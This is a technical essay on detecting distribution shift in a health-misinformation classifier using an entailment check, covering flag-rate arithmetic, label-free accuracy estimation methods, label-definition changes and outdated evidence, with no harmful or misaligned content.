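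Using better models won't necessarily stop the classifier and the entailment model from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that the overlap is larger when both models are accurate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

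### Why one disagreement is weak evidence

Even if every premise holds, a disagreement may not come from a shift. The classifier may have made the kind of error it also makes on familiar posts. The post may be hard for any model, for example because it is sarcastic or mixes a true claim with a false one. Or the check itself may be at fault, perhaps because the extracted sentence begins with an "it" whose referent is missing. All three also happen without a shift, so a disagreement on a single decision doesn't seem to be enough to show one.

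In the 2021 test, the check had a detection rate of 78.5% and a false alarm rate of 17.5%. At those rates, only a third of flagged decisions are wrong if the classifier errs on 10% of posts. If it errs on 40%, the check flags 314 wrong decisions and 105 right ones for every 1,000 posts, so three-quarters of the flagged decisions are wrong. Whether a flagged decision is probably right or probably wrong therefore depends on the classifier's error rate, which nobody knows after a shift.

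A single flag is also weak evidence that a post is about the new topic, as the earlier AUROC example showed. Even if errors are four times as common on that topic and one post in ten is about it, a flag raises the probability that a post is about it only from 10% to about 16%.

### What a stream of decisions reveals

A long run of decisions is much more informative than a single one. When the classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 40%, the flag rate rises from 23.6% to 41.9%, which increases the expected number of flags in 200 posts from 47 to 84. The standard error of the flag rate is about 3 percentage points at that sample size, so the rise is about six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

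Fewer posts can be enough to detect a large change. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would need at least 6 flags in 10 posts, 9 in 20 or 18 in 50. It would detect this fourfold rise in errors about 20%, 47% and 84% of the time. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% raises the flag rate by only 3 percentage points, which is about one standard error over 200 posts.

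These calculations treat the posts as independent. A hundred copies of one viral post amount to roughly one independent test of the check, so a monitor should remove duplicates before counting flags.

### The same rise without any harm to the classifier

The flag rate also rises if the classifier's error rate stays at 10% but the false alarm rate doubles to 35%, which could happen if the entailment model wasn't trained on the new outbreak's vocabulary. The flag rate is then 39.4%, almost as high as when the classifier's errors quadrupled.

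| Situation | Classifier's error rate | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flag rate | Flagged decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar posts | 10% | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.6% | 33% |
| Classifier gets worse | 40% | 78.5% | 17.5% | 41.9% | 75% |
| Check raises more false alarms | 10% | 78.5% | 35% | 39.4% | 20% |
| Classifier gets worse and check misses more | 40% | 33% | 17.5% | 23.6% | 56% |

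The last row is the most dangerous case, and it shows that a steady flag rate doesn't prove the classifier is still working. The classifier makes four times as many mistakes, but the check's detection rate falls to 33% and the flag rate doesn't change. About 35% of the decisions that pass the check are now wrong, compared with 3% before.

### Why more unlabelled posts don't settle it

With enough posts, a monitor could distinguish a flag rate of 41.9% from one of 39.4%. But a false alarm rate of 37.8% would produce a flag rate of 41.9% even if the classifier had not got worse. With more unlabelled posts, the monitor could estimate the flag rate more precisely but could not determine its cause, because the formula has one known quantity and three unknowns.

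This problem also affects methods other than entailment checks. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method can estimate accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new data alone. Every such estimate relies on an assumption about how the data changed and may fail if they changed in another way.

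Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, for classifiers that return several plausible labels when unsure. They construct two settings with the same labelled old data and the same new inputs, but different correct labels for some of those inputs. A method without new labels must behave the same way in both settings, so to be reliable in both, it has to return more labels than necessary in one. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help, because the proof already allows for an unlimited number. But the proof also allows any kind of shift, and unlabelled data can be enough if only the mix of labels changes.

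An entailment check can use outside evidence, which these proofs leave out. Two outbreaks could produce identical posts even if the disease spreads through skin contact in only one of them. A classifier that uses only the posts can't distinguish the outbreaks, but an entailment check could do so using a health agency's page. This is the best reason to expect more from an entailment check than from a monitor that uses only the inputs. Measuring how often the check interprets such pages correctly in the new setting still requires labels.

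### What a small labelled sample adds

The two explanations for the higher flag rate imply very different error rates, so labelling a few posts is usually enough to tell which is right. Among 50 randomly chosen posts, a moderator should find about 5 wrong decisions if the check is at fault and about 20 if the classifier is. The sample can be even smaller if it contains only flagged posts. Among 20 of those, about 4 decisions should be wrong if the check is at fault and about 15 if the classifier is. As before, the sample should also include some posts that passed the check.

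Labels and flags can also work together. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a model label a large number of inputs, then use a few true labels to correct its bias. If an entailment check played that role, with each flag counting as a presumed error, the estimate would be

error rate = flag rate on unlabelled posts + (error rate in sample − flag rate in sample)

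Suppose the check flags 41.9% of all posts. In a labelled sample of 100, it flags 46 and the classifier is wrong on 43. The sample has a higher share of flagged posts than the full set, so it probably has a higher share of errors too, and the estimated error rate for all posts is 41.9 + 43 − 46 = 38.9%. This correction removes the check's bias even if the check is poor, as long as the labelled posts are a random sample.

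A poor check makes the estimate noisier, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both flag rates by a weight that their method adjusts over time. The flags help more when the check still works. With plenty of unlabelled posts and the best weight, they would cut the variance of the estimate by about 37% if the classifier gets worse but the check doesn't. If the false alarm rate doubles instead, they would cut it by only 7%, and most of the information would come from the labels.

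A monitor that runs an ordinary 5% test every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Zhang and colleagues use bounds that hold at all times at once, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. Earlier monitors that used no labels offered similar guarantees only if the classifier was calibrated in a certain way, which is hard to verify after a shift.

A system needs many more labelled posts if it must provide a separate guarantee for each label. With two labels, a 90% coverage target for each and 90% confidence overall, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 36 labelled posts per label before it can do better than always including that label. Halving the permitted error in its thresholds takes about four times as many labelled posts. Telling a fourfold rise in errors from a faulty check is much easier.

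### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Before anyone used an entailment model this way under distribution shift, researchers estimated accuracy from disagreement between models, usually ones trained for the same task. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only random choices such as the order of the images. Two copies that were each wrong on 10% of new images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate, even for models that were wrong about half the time.

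"Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement" proves that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals their error rate on average if the runs are calibrated as a group. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, 80% of runs choose label A and 20% choose label B. Two random runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the runs are calibrated, A is correct for 80% of these images and B for the rest, so a random run is wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. But if a shift makes A correct for only half the images and B for the other half, while the runs choose labels as before, a random run is wrong 50% of the time and disagreement stays at 32%.

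The match between disagreement and error held approximately for many shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but not for all of them. For models pretrained on a large image collection, it failed on shifts from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the method is circular, because checking calibration on the new data requires the labels that the method was meant to replace. They also found that groups of models were less well calibrated where their members disagreed more, even on familiar data, so the error estimate is least reliable when it is high.

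Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many neural networks on familiar and new data and found a pattern that doesn't need calibration. When the networks' accuracies on the two datasets followed a straight line, after a standard rescaling, agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so one can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on new data from its known accuracy on familiar data. For a network with 95% accuracy on a well-known set of small photographs, the agreement line gives an estimate of 88.6% on a re-collected version of the set, while the accuracy line gives 87.9%.

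The method was accurate to within about 2 percentage points on datasets where the pattern held. The pattern didn't hold for tissue slides from different hospitals, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. That failure is visible without labels because the agreement points scatter. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, the two lines matched only for neural networks.

Neither method applies directly to an entailment check, because the second model has a different task and different training data. Those differences are also what make the check appealing. If two copies of a health classifier had both learned to trust posts written like news reports, they would both accept a false post in that style, but outside evidence could contradict them.

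### Detecting harmful shifts

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which tests whether a shift is harmful without estimating accuracy. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. If the new classifiers can easily do both, the training data don't determine the right labels for those inputs, and the original classifier's decisions there are doubtful. Detectron does the same with batches of familiar data for comparison, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is unusually high.

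Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if extra disagreement is frequent enough, the distribution of inputs has changed. If two batches came from the same distribution, neither would be more likely to produce the larger number of disagreements. The theorem requires inputs that the new classifiers haven't trained on, but the practical test reuses its few inputs for training. Extra disagreement also doesn't show that accuracy fell, though in one experiment the inputs that the new classifiers disagreed on first tended to be ones the original classifier got wrong.

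*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses a similar model, called a critic, to bound the classifier's error. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two disagree on new data minus the rate on familiar data. If the classifier's error on familiar data is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of familiar inputs and 45% of new ones, the discrepancy is 40 points and the bound on the classifier's error on new data is 50%. The bound holds if the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic. Checking this condition requires labels for the new data.

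### What work from 2025 and 2026 added

Detectron needs the original training data and new training for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids both by learning a range of plausible final layers for the classifier in advance. At each check, D3M samples predictions from that range and measures how far they can differ from the classifier's usual decisions. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

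| New data | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected photographs | 37%, 54%, 83% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97%, 100%, 96% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 24%, 57%, 82% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

The comparison with Detectron is probably biased towards D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 10%, while their Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. D3M's results also varied widely between runs on the heart data. Its main advantages are that it needs less computation and raises few alarms when a shift does no harm, as on hospital records from later years, where the classifier's accuracy barely fell. The guarantee that harmless shifts won't trigger alarms depends on assumptions about the shift.

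Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how both Detectron and the 2023 error bound train their models to disagree. Training can reach the best possible value of its objective without reaching the largest possible discrepancy. When this happens, the error bound can be too low, or the test can miss a shift. Their proposed objective doesn't have this flaw in theory. Training with it produced a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested and made the shift test more sensitive.

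Unfamiliar inputs can still cause false alarms when they do no harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes CALD, a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. In a controlled test, rotating the boundary between two classes harmed the model's predictions, but sliding the inputs along that boundary didn't. CALD raised no alarm for small slides but did for larger ones. It also gave false alarms on a minority of harmless shifts in real data, which the paper describes as a realistic limit for this kind of monitor when it has no labels.

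*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that a detector eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted text streams. In 106 of them, either the alarm came before the shift or a matching unshifted stream also set off an alarm, so the validated detection rate was 86.8%. These figures measure how often the detector detected a change in the text, and such a change may not make the classifier less accurate.

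Recent work also tests whether disagreement can identify errors in single answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* measures how improbable an answer is under a second model. It reports that, on exam questions, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.73 for identifying errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be more capable than the first. On trivia questions without a supporting text, though, the first model's uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

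Disagreement can't reveal mistakes that both models make, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some exist. They give two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. In tests on 15 language models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could prove that at least 11% were.

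The entailment model could also be tested for contradictions. If it labels both "Mpox spreads mainly through skin contact" and "Mpox does not spread mainly through skin contact" as supported by the same passage, at least one label is wrong. A rise in such contradictions after a shift would suggest that the check has got worse, which the flag rate alone can't show. But this test can't catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two labels are consistent.

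Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find these hidden errors from the models' internal activity. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on data like its training data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets, losing about half of its advantage over guessing.

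## Which kinds of shift the check can see

A shift can affect the classifier, the evidence a search finds, or the meaning of the claim. An entailment check is most useful when the shift harms only the classifier. The table gives the likely outcome for the health classifier under six kinds of change. Most of these outcomes are inferred from how the parts work, because the 2021 test by Chen and colleagues changed several things at once. The last column lists the closest experiments, most of which tested other kinds of model.

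| What changes | Classifier | Entailment verdict | Flag | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, but not meaning | Errs if it learned style as a cue | Correct if the claim is clear | Helps | Misleading questions |
| Topic | Errs more often | Correct if the evidence is explicit, often neutral otherwise | Helps, but with more false alarms | Implied entailment |
| Mix of labels | Same decisions, wrong probabilities | Unchanged | Catches single errors, but the total can mislead | None |
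| Definition of a label | Keeps the old definition | Keeps it too, unless the claim changes | Silent | Content moderation, product search |
| No label fits | Picks one anyway | Neutral | Depends on the rule for neutral verdicts | Unanswerable questions |
| Facts, after the evidence was written | May reflect the old facts | Follows the old page | Silent or a false alarm | Outdated documents |

### A new style with the same meaning

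Suppose false posts about COVID-19 start to imitate news reports, as in "Officials confirmed on Monday that antibiotics cure COVID-19." If a classifier has learned to associate news style with truth, it labels this post accurate with 0.95 confidence. The change in style doesn't alter the health agency's page, which reads "Antibiotics do not work against COVID-19." If the hypothesis is "Antibiotics cure COVID-19", the correct verdict is contradiction and the check flags the mistake. If the hypothesis keeps "Officials confirmed on Monday", the correct verdict is probably neutral, because the page doesn't mention any announcement.

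The check should help most when the classifier relied on a surface cue and the evidence still contains the answer. The closest experimental support is the 2021 test on questions designed to mislead, where the off-the-shelf entailment model did well. Entailment models use shortcuts too, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment, so the check works only where the two models' shortcuts differ.

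Many changes of style don't make a classifier less accurate. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative movie reviews. It was 93.8% accurate on movie reviews and 94.4% accurate on reviews of businesses. A good check would raise no alarm after such a change. But a check would raise false alarms if the classifier could handle the new style and the entailment model couldn't, for example because it didn't connect "the rona" with COVID-19.

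### A new topic

Posts about mpox contain new facts as well as new words. If a health agency's page states those facts explicitly, the check can catch the classifier's mistakes, as in the earlier skin-contact example.

Early in an outbreak, however, the only evidence may be a research report that reads "Of 120 patients, 112 had touched another patient's rash, and none had only shared a room with one." This supports a post about skin contact, but the reader has to infer the connection. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model separately on each of four standard entailment datasets and tested it on explicit and implied entailments. It recognised 91% to 98% of the explicit ones. It recognised 50% to 53% of the implied ones after training on any of three datasets, and 71% after training on the fourth, which people had written to be difficult.

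These results suggest that a new topic can increase false alarms even if the entailment model works as before. The version trained on MNLI missed 3.5% of explicit entailments and 47.2% of implied ones. If, hypothetically, the evidence for correct "accurate" decisions were implied for 30% of COVID-19 posts and 80% of early mpox posts, the false alarm rate on those decisions would rise from about 17% to 38%. Havaldar and colleagues used everyday conversations and social situations, so the miss rates for medical text could be quite different.

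Evidence in technical language probably has a similar effect. "Transmission occurs predominantly by cutaneous inoculation" states the answer, but a model can use it only if it has learned the vocabulary. A system could add a plain-language version, but the rewording might change the meaning.

The new topic may also be too unfamiliar for the checking model. *How to Train Your Fact Verifier* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checking models on news from before the first COVID-19 vaccine, from the year after it and from the war in Ukraine. The models did little better than guessing on all three. The topic may not be the only reason, because the training datasets also differed from the news collection in structure and labels.

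### A new mix of labels

If misleading posts become rarer but otherwise stay the same, each post still gets the same decision and the same entailment verdict, even though the probability that a given decision is right changes.

Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of misleading posts and 10% of accurate ones, and a crude classifier labels a post misleading whenever it contains the phrase. The next table uses the earlier detection rate of 78.5% and false alarm rate of 17.5% for both labels.

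| Per 1,000 posts | Half are misleading | One in ten is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "Misleading" decisions | 250 | 130 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 20% | 69% |
| Share of these that the check flags | 30% | 60% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 35% | 15% |
| Share of all decisions that the check flags | 39% | 27% |

The overall flag rate falls, as it should, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes in total. But most of its "misleading" decisions are now wrong, and a monitor would notice this only by counting flags separately for each label. Label counts alone would also reveal the change, since "misleading" decisions fall by almost half. These figures come from arithmetic on invented posts, not from an experiment.

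### A new definition of a label

Suppose the platform used to call a post misleading only if it was false, but now also counts true posts that leave out a serious risk. One post reads, "Most people recover from mpox without treatment." The classifier labels it accurate with 0.95 confidence. According to the health agency's page, most people recover without treatment, but the disease can kill young children. The page entails the post's statement, so the decision passes the check even though the post is misleading under the new definition.

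If a label's definition changes after training, the classifier still applies the old definition, and its decision can be wrong under the new one. The check doesn't flag the error because the claim it tests is also written to match the old definition. A better search or a more accurate entailment model wouldn't catch it.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a policy revision affects a classifier, using 50,000 social media posts about conflict between men and women, each labeled with one of four risk levels. The revision added exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person, and changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not their content. Averaged across the four levels, a fine-tuned model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and its recall from 76.6% to 65.6%.

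An entailment check has an advantage here because a person can edit its hypothesis, which is ordinary text. For the mpox post, the system could keep the factual check and add a second one, with the post as the premise and "This post mentions that mpox can be dangerous for some people" as the hypothesis. The correct verdict is neutral, which for this hypothesis means that the post leaves out the risk. The system can then flag the "accurate" decision without retraining either model.

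The check should work when a person can express the new rule as a sentence that can be judged true or false from the available text. It is less promising for rules that depend on tone or have many exceptions. Lu and colleagues also tested a language model that received the policy in its prompt, without training on the task. Its average precision fell less than the fine-tuned model's, from about 50% under the old policy to 46% under the new one, but was much lower under both. Their own system, which compares each post with stored examples, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. It needed new labels for the affected examples, but not a new model.

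Training can make a model better at following written rules. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on policies that contradict each other, so the correct label for a text depended on the policy. The model therefore couldn't get the right answers by memorising what hate speech usually looks like. On policies and texts held out from training, it reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment. But Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out rules that require judging whether a claim is true. Such a model could check whether a health post mentions a risk, but not whether the risk is real.

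### Amazon's entailment-style classifier

*Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta et al., 2024) uses entailment to retrain a classifier after its label definitions changed. For each customer search, Amazon labels a product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. New guidelines relaxed some of the conditions for these labels. Clothes for a three-year-old, for example, used to be irrelevant to a search for a two-year-old's clothes but now count as a substitute.

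The method first gets the old label from the old model. If that label is "irrelevant", it uses four hypotheses: one is "remained irrelevant match", and the other three are "changed from irrelevant to" followed by each of the other labels. During retraining, one hypothesis is true and the others are false. For a new pair, the retrained model scores all four, and the hypothesis with the highest score gives the new label.

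Roychowdhury and colleagues tested this on 62,500 pairs in 12 languages, relabelled under the new guidelines. The table shows macro-F1 by the number of new labels used for retraining. Each hypothesis was in the same language as the search.

| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | All (about 44,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, not retrained | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary retraining | 24.5 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
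| Entailment with label names only | 25.0 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Entailment with label changes | 31.2 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 44.0 |

Describing the label change helped at every training set size, but with 100 labeled examples or fewer, keeping the old model unchanged would have worked better. With 1,000 or more, entailment using only label names did no better than ordinary retraining. The gain therefore seems to come from telling the model the old label and how it might have changed, rather than from the entailment format.

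The method did far better on an artificial change to news articles, with a macro-F1 of 73.1 after ten labels, compared with 24.4 for ordinary retraining. That test was much easier because every article that had been irrelevant became relevant, so the old label, which the method received as an input, was enough to determine the answer for half the articles.

The data savings come from Amazon's own use of the method with a larger model. The new guidelines had lowered the old model's macro-F1 by about 8 percentage points. After retraining with new labels for a quarter of the old pairs, the entailment version scored 1.6 points above the original level, while ordinary retraining on the same quarter left the score about 4 points below it. Roychowdhury and colleagues count this as a 75% saving in direct labelling costs compared with relabelling everything.

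This is good evidence that entailment-style training can reduce the number of labels needed after a definition changes, but weaker evidence that rewriting a claim works without new labels. Amazon's hypotheses name the old and new labels but don't explain the new rule, so the model still has to learn the rule from examples. The entailment model also replaces the classifier, so there is no separate check on its decisions.

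### An input that fits no label

The question "Is the mpox vaccine clinic open on Saturday?" is neither accurate nor misleading, but the classifier still has to assign one of those labels, and it might assign "accurate" with high confidence. If the system turns the question into the claim "The mpox vaccine clinic is open on Saturday" and finds no evidence, the entailment model returns "neutral".

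If the system treats neutral verdicts as missing answers, it may accept this post based on the classifier's confidence. The system could distinguish such posts from those where the search merely failed by first checking whether the post, as the premise, entails the hypothesis "This post makes a factual claim about health."

Entailment models are suited to such questions because they can handle labels that a classifier never saw in training. The survey *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes work that uses them this way. However, the system needs a minimum score for accepting a label. The entailment classifiers in *BTZSC* choose the label with the highest score, so without a minimum, a post that fits none of the labels would still get one.

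The closest experiment is the 2021 test on unanswerable questions. These resemble posts that fit no label, since every available answer is wrong in both cases. But the questions came with a relevant passage, so a neutral verdict was more informative there than it is when a search fails to find one.

### Facts that have changed since the evidence was written

Suppose health agencies used to recommend one dose of an mpox vaccine and now recommend two. The check's value depends on which page the search finds:

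- For the post "One dose is enough", the classifier still outputs "accurate". The new page contradicts the post, so the check catches the mistake.
- For the same post, the old page supports the outdated decision, so the check is silent.
- For the post "You need two doses", the classifier correctly outputs "accurate". The old page contradicts the post, so the check raises a false alarm.

When the page is out of date, the entailment model can correctly judge how the two texts relate and still mislead the system. A language model used as the checker might detect that the advice has changed, but its own knowledge can also be out of date. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 about guidelines that had changed. It chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%.

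A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer when shown an outdated document. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave language models genuine but outdated documents on questions they had answered correctly without help. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones and Qwen changed 37%. These models were answering questions, not judging entailment, so the rates may not apply to an entailment check.

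Adding dates to the text made little difference. When Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date of the question in 50 cases, the models' answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. For a health check, it therefore seems safer to remove withdrawn pages before the entailment step than to rely on the model to infer their status from dates.

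Detecting outdated sources requires a reliable record of which pages are current. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked language models to spot answers that cited a replaced internet standard. Given only titles, dates and summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24. When they added an incomplete record that listed the old standards as still in force, it caught 1, and the other three models also caught fewer than before. Marking a page as current because nobody has recorded a replacement could be worse than giving no status at all.

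### Unusual inputs and unsupported decisions

An input-novelty detector measures how unusual a text looks but does not check whether the classifier's decision is right. A common method is to train a language model on the classifier's training texts and compute each new text's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the text's words.

Arora and colleagues found that perplexity separated movie reviews from business reviews almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987), although the classifier was just as accurate on both. Perplexity barely distinguished original movie reviews from versions that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their meaning (AUROC 0.535). Repetition can lower a text's perplexity below that of the training data, because repeated words are easy to predict.

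Novelty detectors built from the classifier's own features have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance from the training images in the classifier's feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, near chance, because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats.

Two health posts illustrate the difference between the check and a novelty detector:

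- **Caught only by the check:** "COVID-19 vaccines do not reduce the risk of severe illness" uses familiar words in a familiar style, so its perplexity is low. If the classifier labels it accurate, a health agency's page can contradict it.
- **Caught only by the novelty detector:** A false post about a newly named virus has high perplexity because the name is new. If no agency has published anything about the virus, the verdict is neutral and the check has no answer.

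The experiments support the claims about perplexity. The claims about the check are reasoning, since Arora and colleagues didn't test one.

Together, the two signals can indicate what to investigate. If posts look more unusual but flags stay level, the change may be harmless. If flags rise while posts look familiar, a change in the facts or in the mix of labels is more likely. Neither signal would reveal a new label definition, because the posts look the same and the old claim still gets the same verdict, so the platform has to give the system the new definition.

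## When a second opinion adds information

Even an entailment check that is usually right is useless if the classifier's own probabilities already contain everything the check reveals about which decisions are wrong. Kalita and Singh give a condition under which this happens and prove it for the perturbation checks mentioned earlier, which re-run an image classifier on altered copies of an image. Their reasoning doesn't depend on where the second signal comes from, so it also applies to an entailment check.

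### The redundancy condition

Let z be the classifier's logits for every label, and let v be the entailment model's verdict. Suppose that among decisions with the same z, the verdict is independent of whether the decision is right. Then no score built from z and v can detect errors with a higher AUROC than the best score built from z alone.

The proof starts with Bayes' rule:

P(right | z, v) = P(right | z) × P(v | right, z) / P(v | z)

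Independence means the verdict v is as common among the right decisions with output z as among all decisions with output z. The fraction is therefore one, and the verdict does not change the probability that the decision is right.

Suppose a moderator can review a fixed number of decisions and wants to catch as many errors as possible. The best choice is to review the decisions most likely to be wrong. No other ranking catches more errors on average, whatever the number of reviews, so this ranking also has the highest AUROC. Since the verdict changes none of the probabilities, the system can produce the same ranking without it.

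The classifier's confidence isn't necessarily the best score that can be built from z. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.90, the health classifier is right on 95% of its "misleading" decisions but only 60% of its "accurate" ones. A rule that corrects for the predicted label would improve on plain confidence without any entailment model. An entailment check that beats plain confidence may therefore still be redundant, so a fair comparison would test it against a corrected score.

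The calibrator in the 2021 test by Chen and colleagues was a rough version of such a score, and the entailment check clearly outperformed it. This suggests that the entailment verdicts added information the calibrator lacked, although the calibrator was trained only on familiar questions.

The redundancy condition is easy to confuse with the independence assumed when updating the odds with Bayes' rule. That independence means that once we know whether a decision is right, the classifier's confidence does not help predict the check's verdict. Independent errors of this kind make a second opinion more valuable. Under the redundancy condition, the verdict does not help predict whether the decision is right once we know the classifier's output. A verdict chosen by coin toss meets both conditions, so independent errors help only if the verdict also correlates with correctness.

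An entailment check is more likely to add information than a perturbation check because it uses outside evidence, which can distinguish posts that the classifier cannot tell apart. A perturbation check gets its signal from the same network and the same image. The entailment check loses this advantage if the search finds nothing relevant or the entailment model misclassifies the evidence.

### What perturbation checks added

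On clean images, Kalita and Singh's consistency score averaged an AUROC of 0.819 for detecting the errors of four convolutional networks, compared with 0.876 for plain confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among decisions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share of altered copies that kept the original label had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing.

They explain this with an inequality. An alteration can change the label only if

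gap ≤ √2 × movement

The gap is the difference between the two highest logits, and the movement is the length of the vector by which the alteration shifts the logits. The classifier's original output already contains the gap, so the score can add information only if the logits of wrong decisions move more, or less, than those of right decisions with the same output. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps, the movement had an AUROC of 0.515 for separating right decisions from wrong ones.

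Consistency helped when something had corrupted the classifier's output. On images with added noise, it beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. A score based only on blurring did better still, with 0.878 against 0.753, probably because blurring removes some of the noise and so tends to reverse decisions that the noise caused. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the score helped most where the classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy furthest.

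They also tested adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to make a classifier fail. Consistency distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83 at the smallest attack size. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacks made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers. An attacker who knew about the check could make attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but then at most 9% of the attacks still changed the label.

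The gain under noise depended on having labelled examples of similar noise. The table shows how much adding the consistency features to a learned rule based on confidence improved its results on noisy images.

| Labelled images used to fit the rule | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
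| Clean images only | 0.009 |

A rule fitted on clean images tends to give little weight to a signal that is redundant on those images. The same could happen to an entailment check. If the verdict adds nothing on COVID-19 posts because the classifier handles them well, a rule fitted on those posts will give it little weight when mpox posts arrive. The rule will give the verdict some weight if it helps on some COVID-19 posts, and in that case the verdict may transfer better than the perturbation score did.

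### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier and the entailment model each favour the wrong one on 20% of posts. How much information the entailment model adds depends on how often both are wrong on the same posts.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 12% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only the classifier wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Only the entailment model wrong | 16% | 8% |
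| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Share of agreed decisions that are right | 64 / 68 = 94% | 72 / 84 = 86% |
| Share of the classifier's errors that cause a disagreement | 80% | 40% |

The errors in the right-hand column have a correlation of 0.5. Each model is as accurate as before, but the check now misses 60% of the classifier's mistakes instead of 20%. It also flags only 16% of posts instead of 32%, so a team that judged the check by how rarely it interrupts moderators would prefer the one that misses more mistakes.

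In both columns, disagreement between the two models lowers the probability that the classifier's decision is right from 80% to 50%. Agreement raises it to 94% in one column but only to 86% in the other. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for comparing models on a particular application, similarly treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data, and disagreement as a strong reason to look again.

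### Where shared errors come from

Many classifiers and entailment models start from language models trained on much the same web text. Both may therefore lack information about mpox or have learned the same false claim about it. The entailment model's output should depend only on whether the premise supports the hypothesis, but the model may favour a hypothesis that resembles statements common in its training data, particularly when the premise is vague.

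The same misleading text can also affect both models. If the premise is the post itself, a phrase such as "officials confirmed" can skew both outputs. Outside evidence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a popular false claim may appear both in the classifier's training data and on the pages the search finds.

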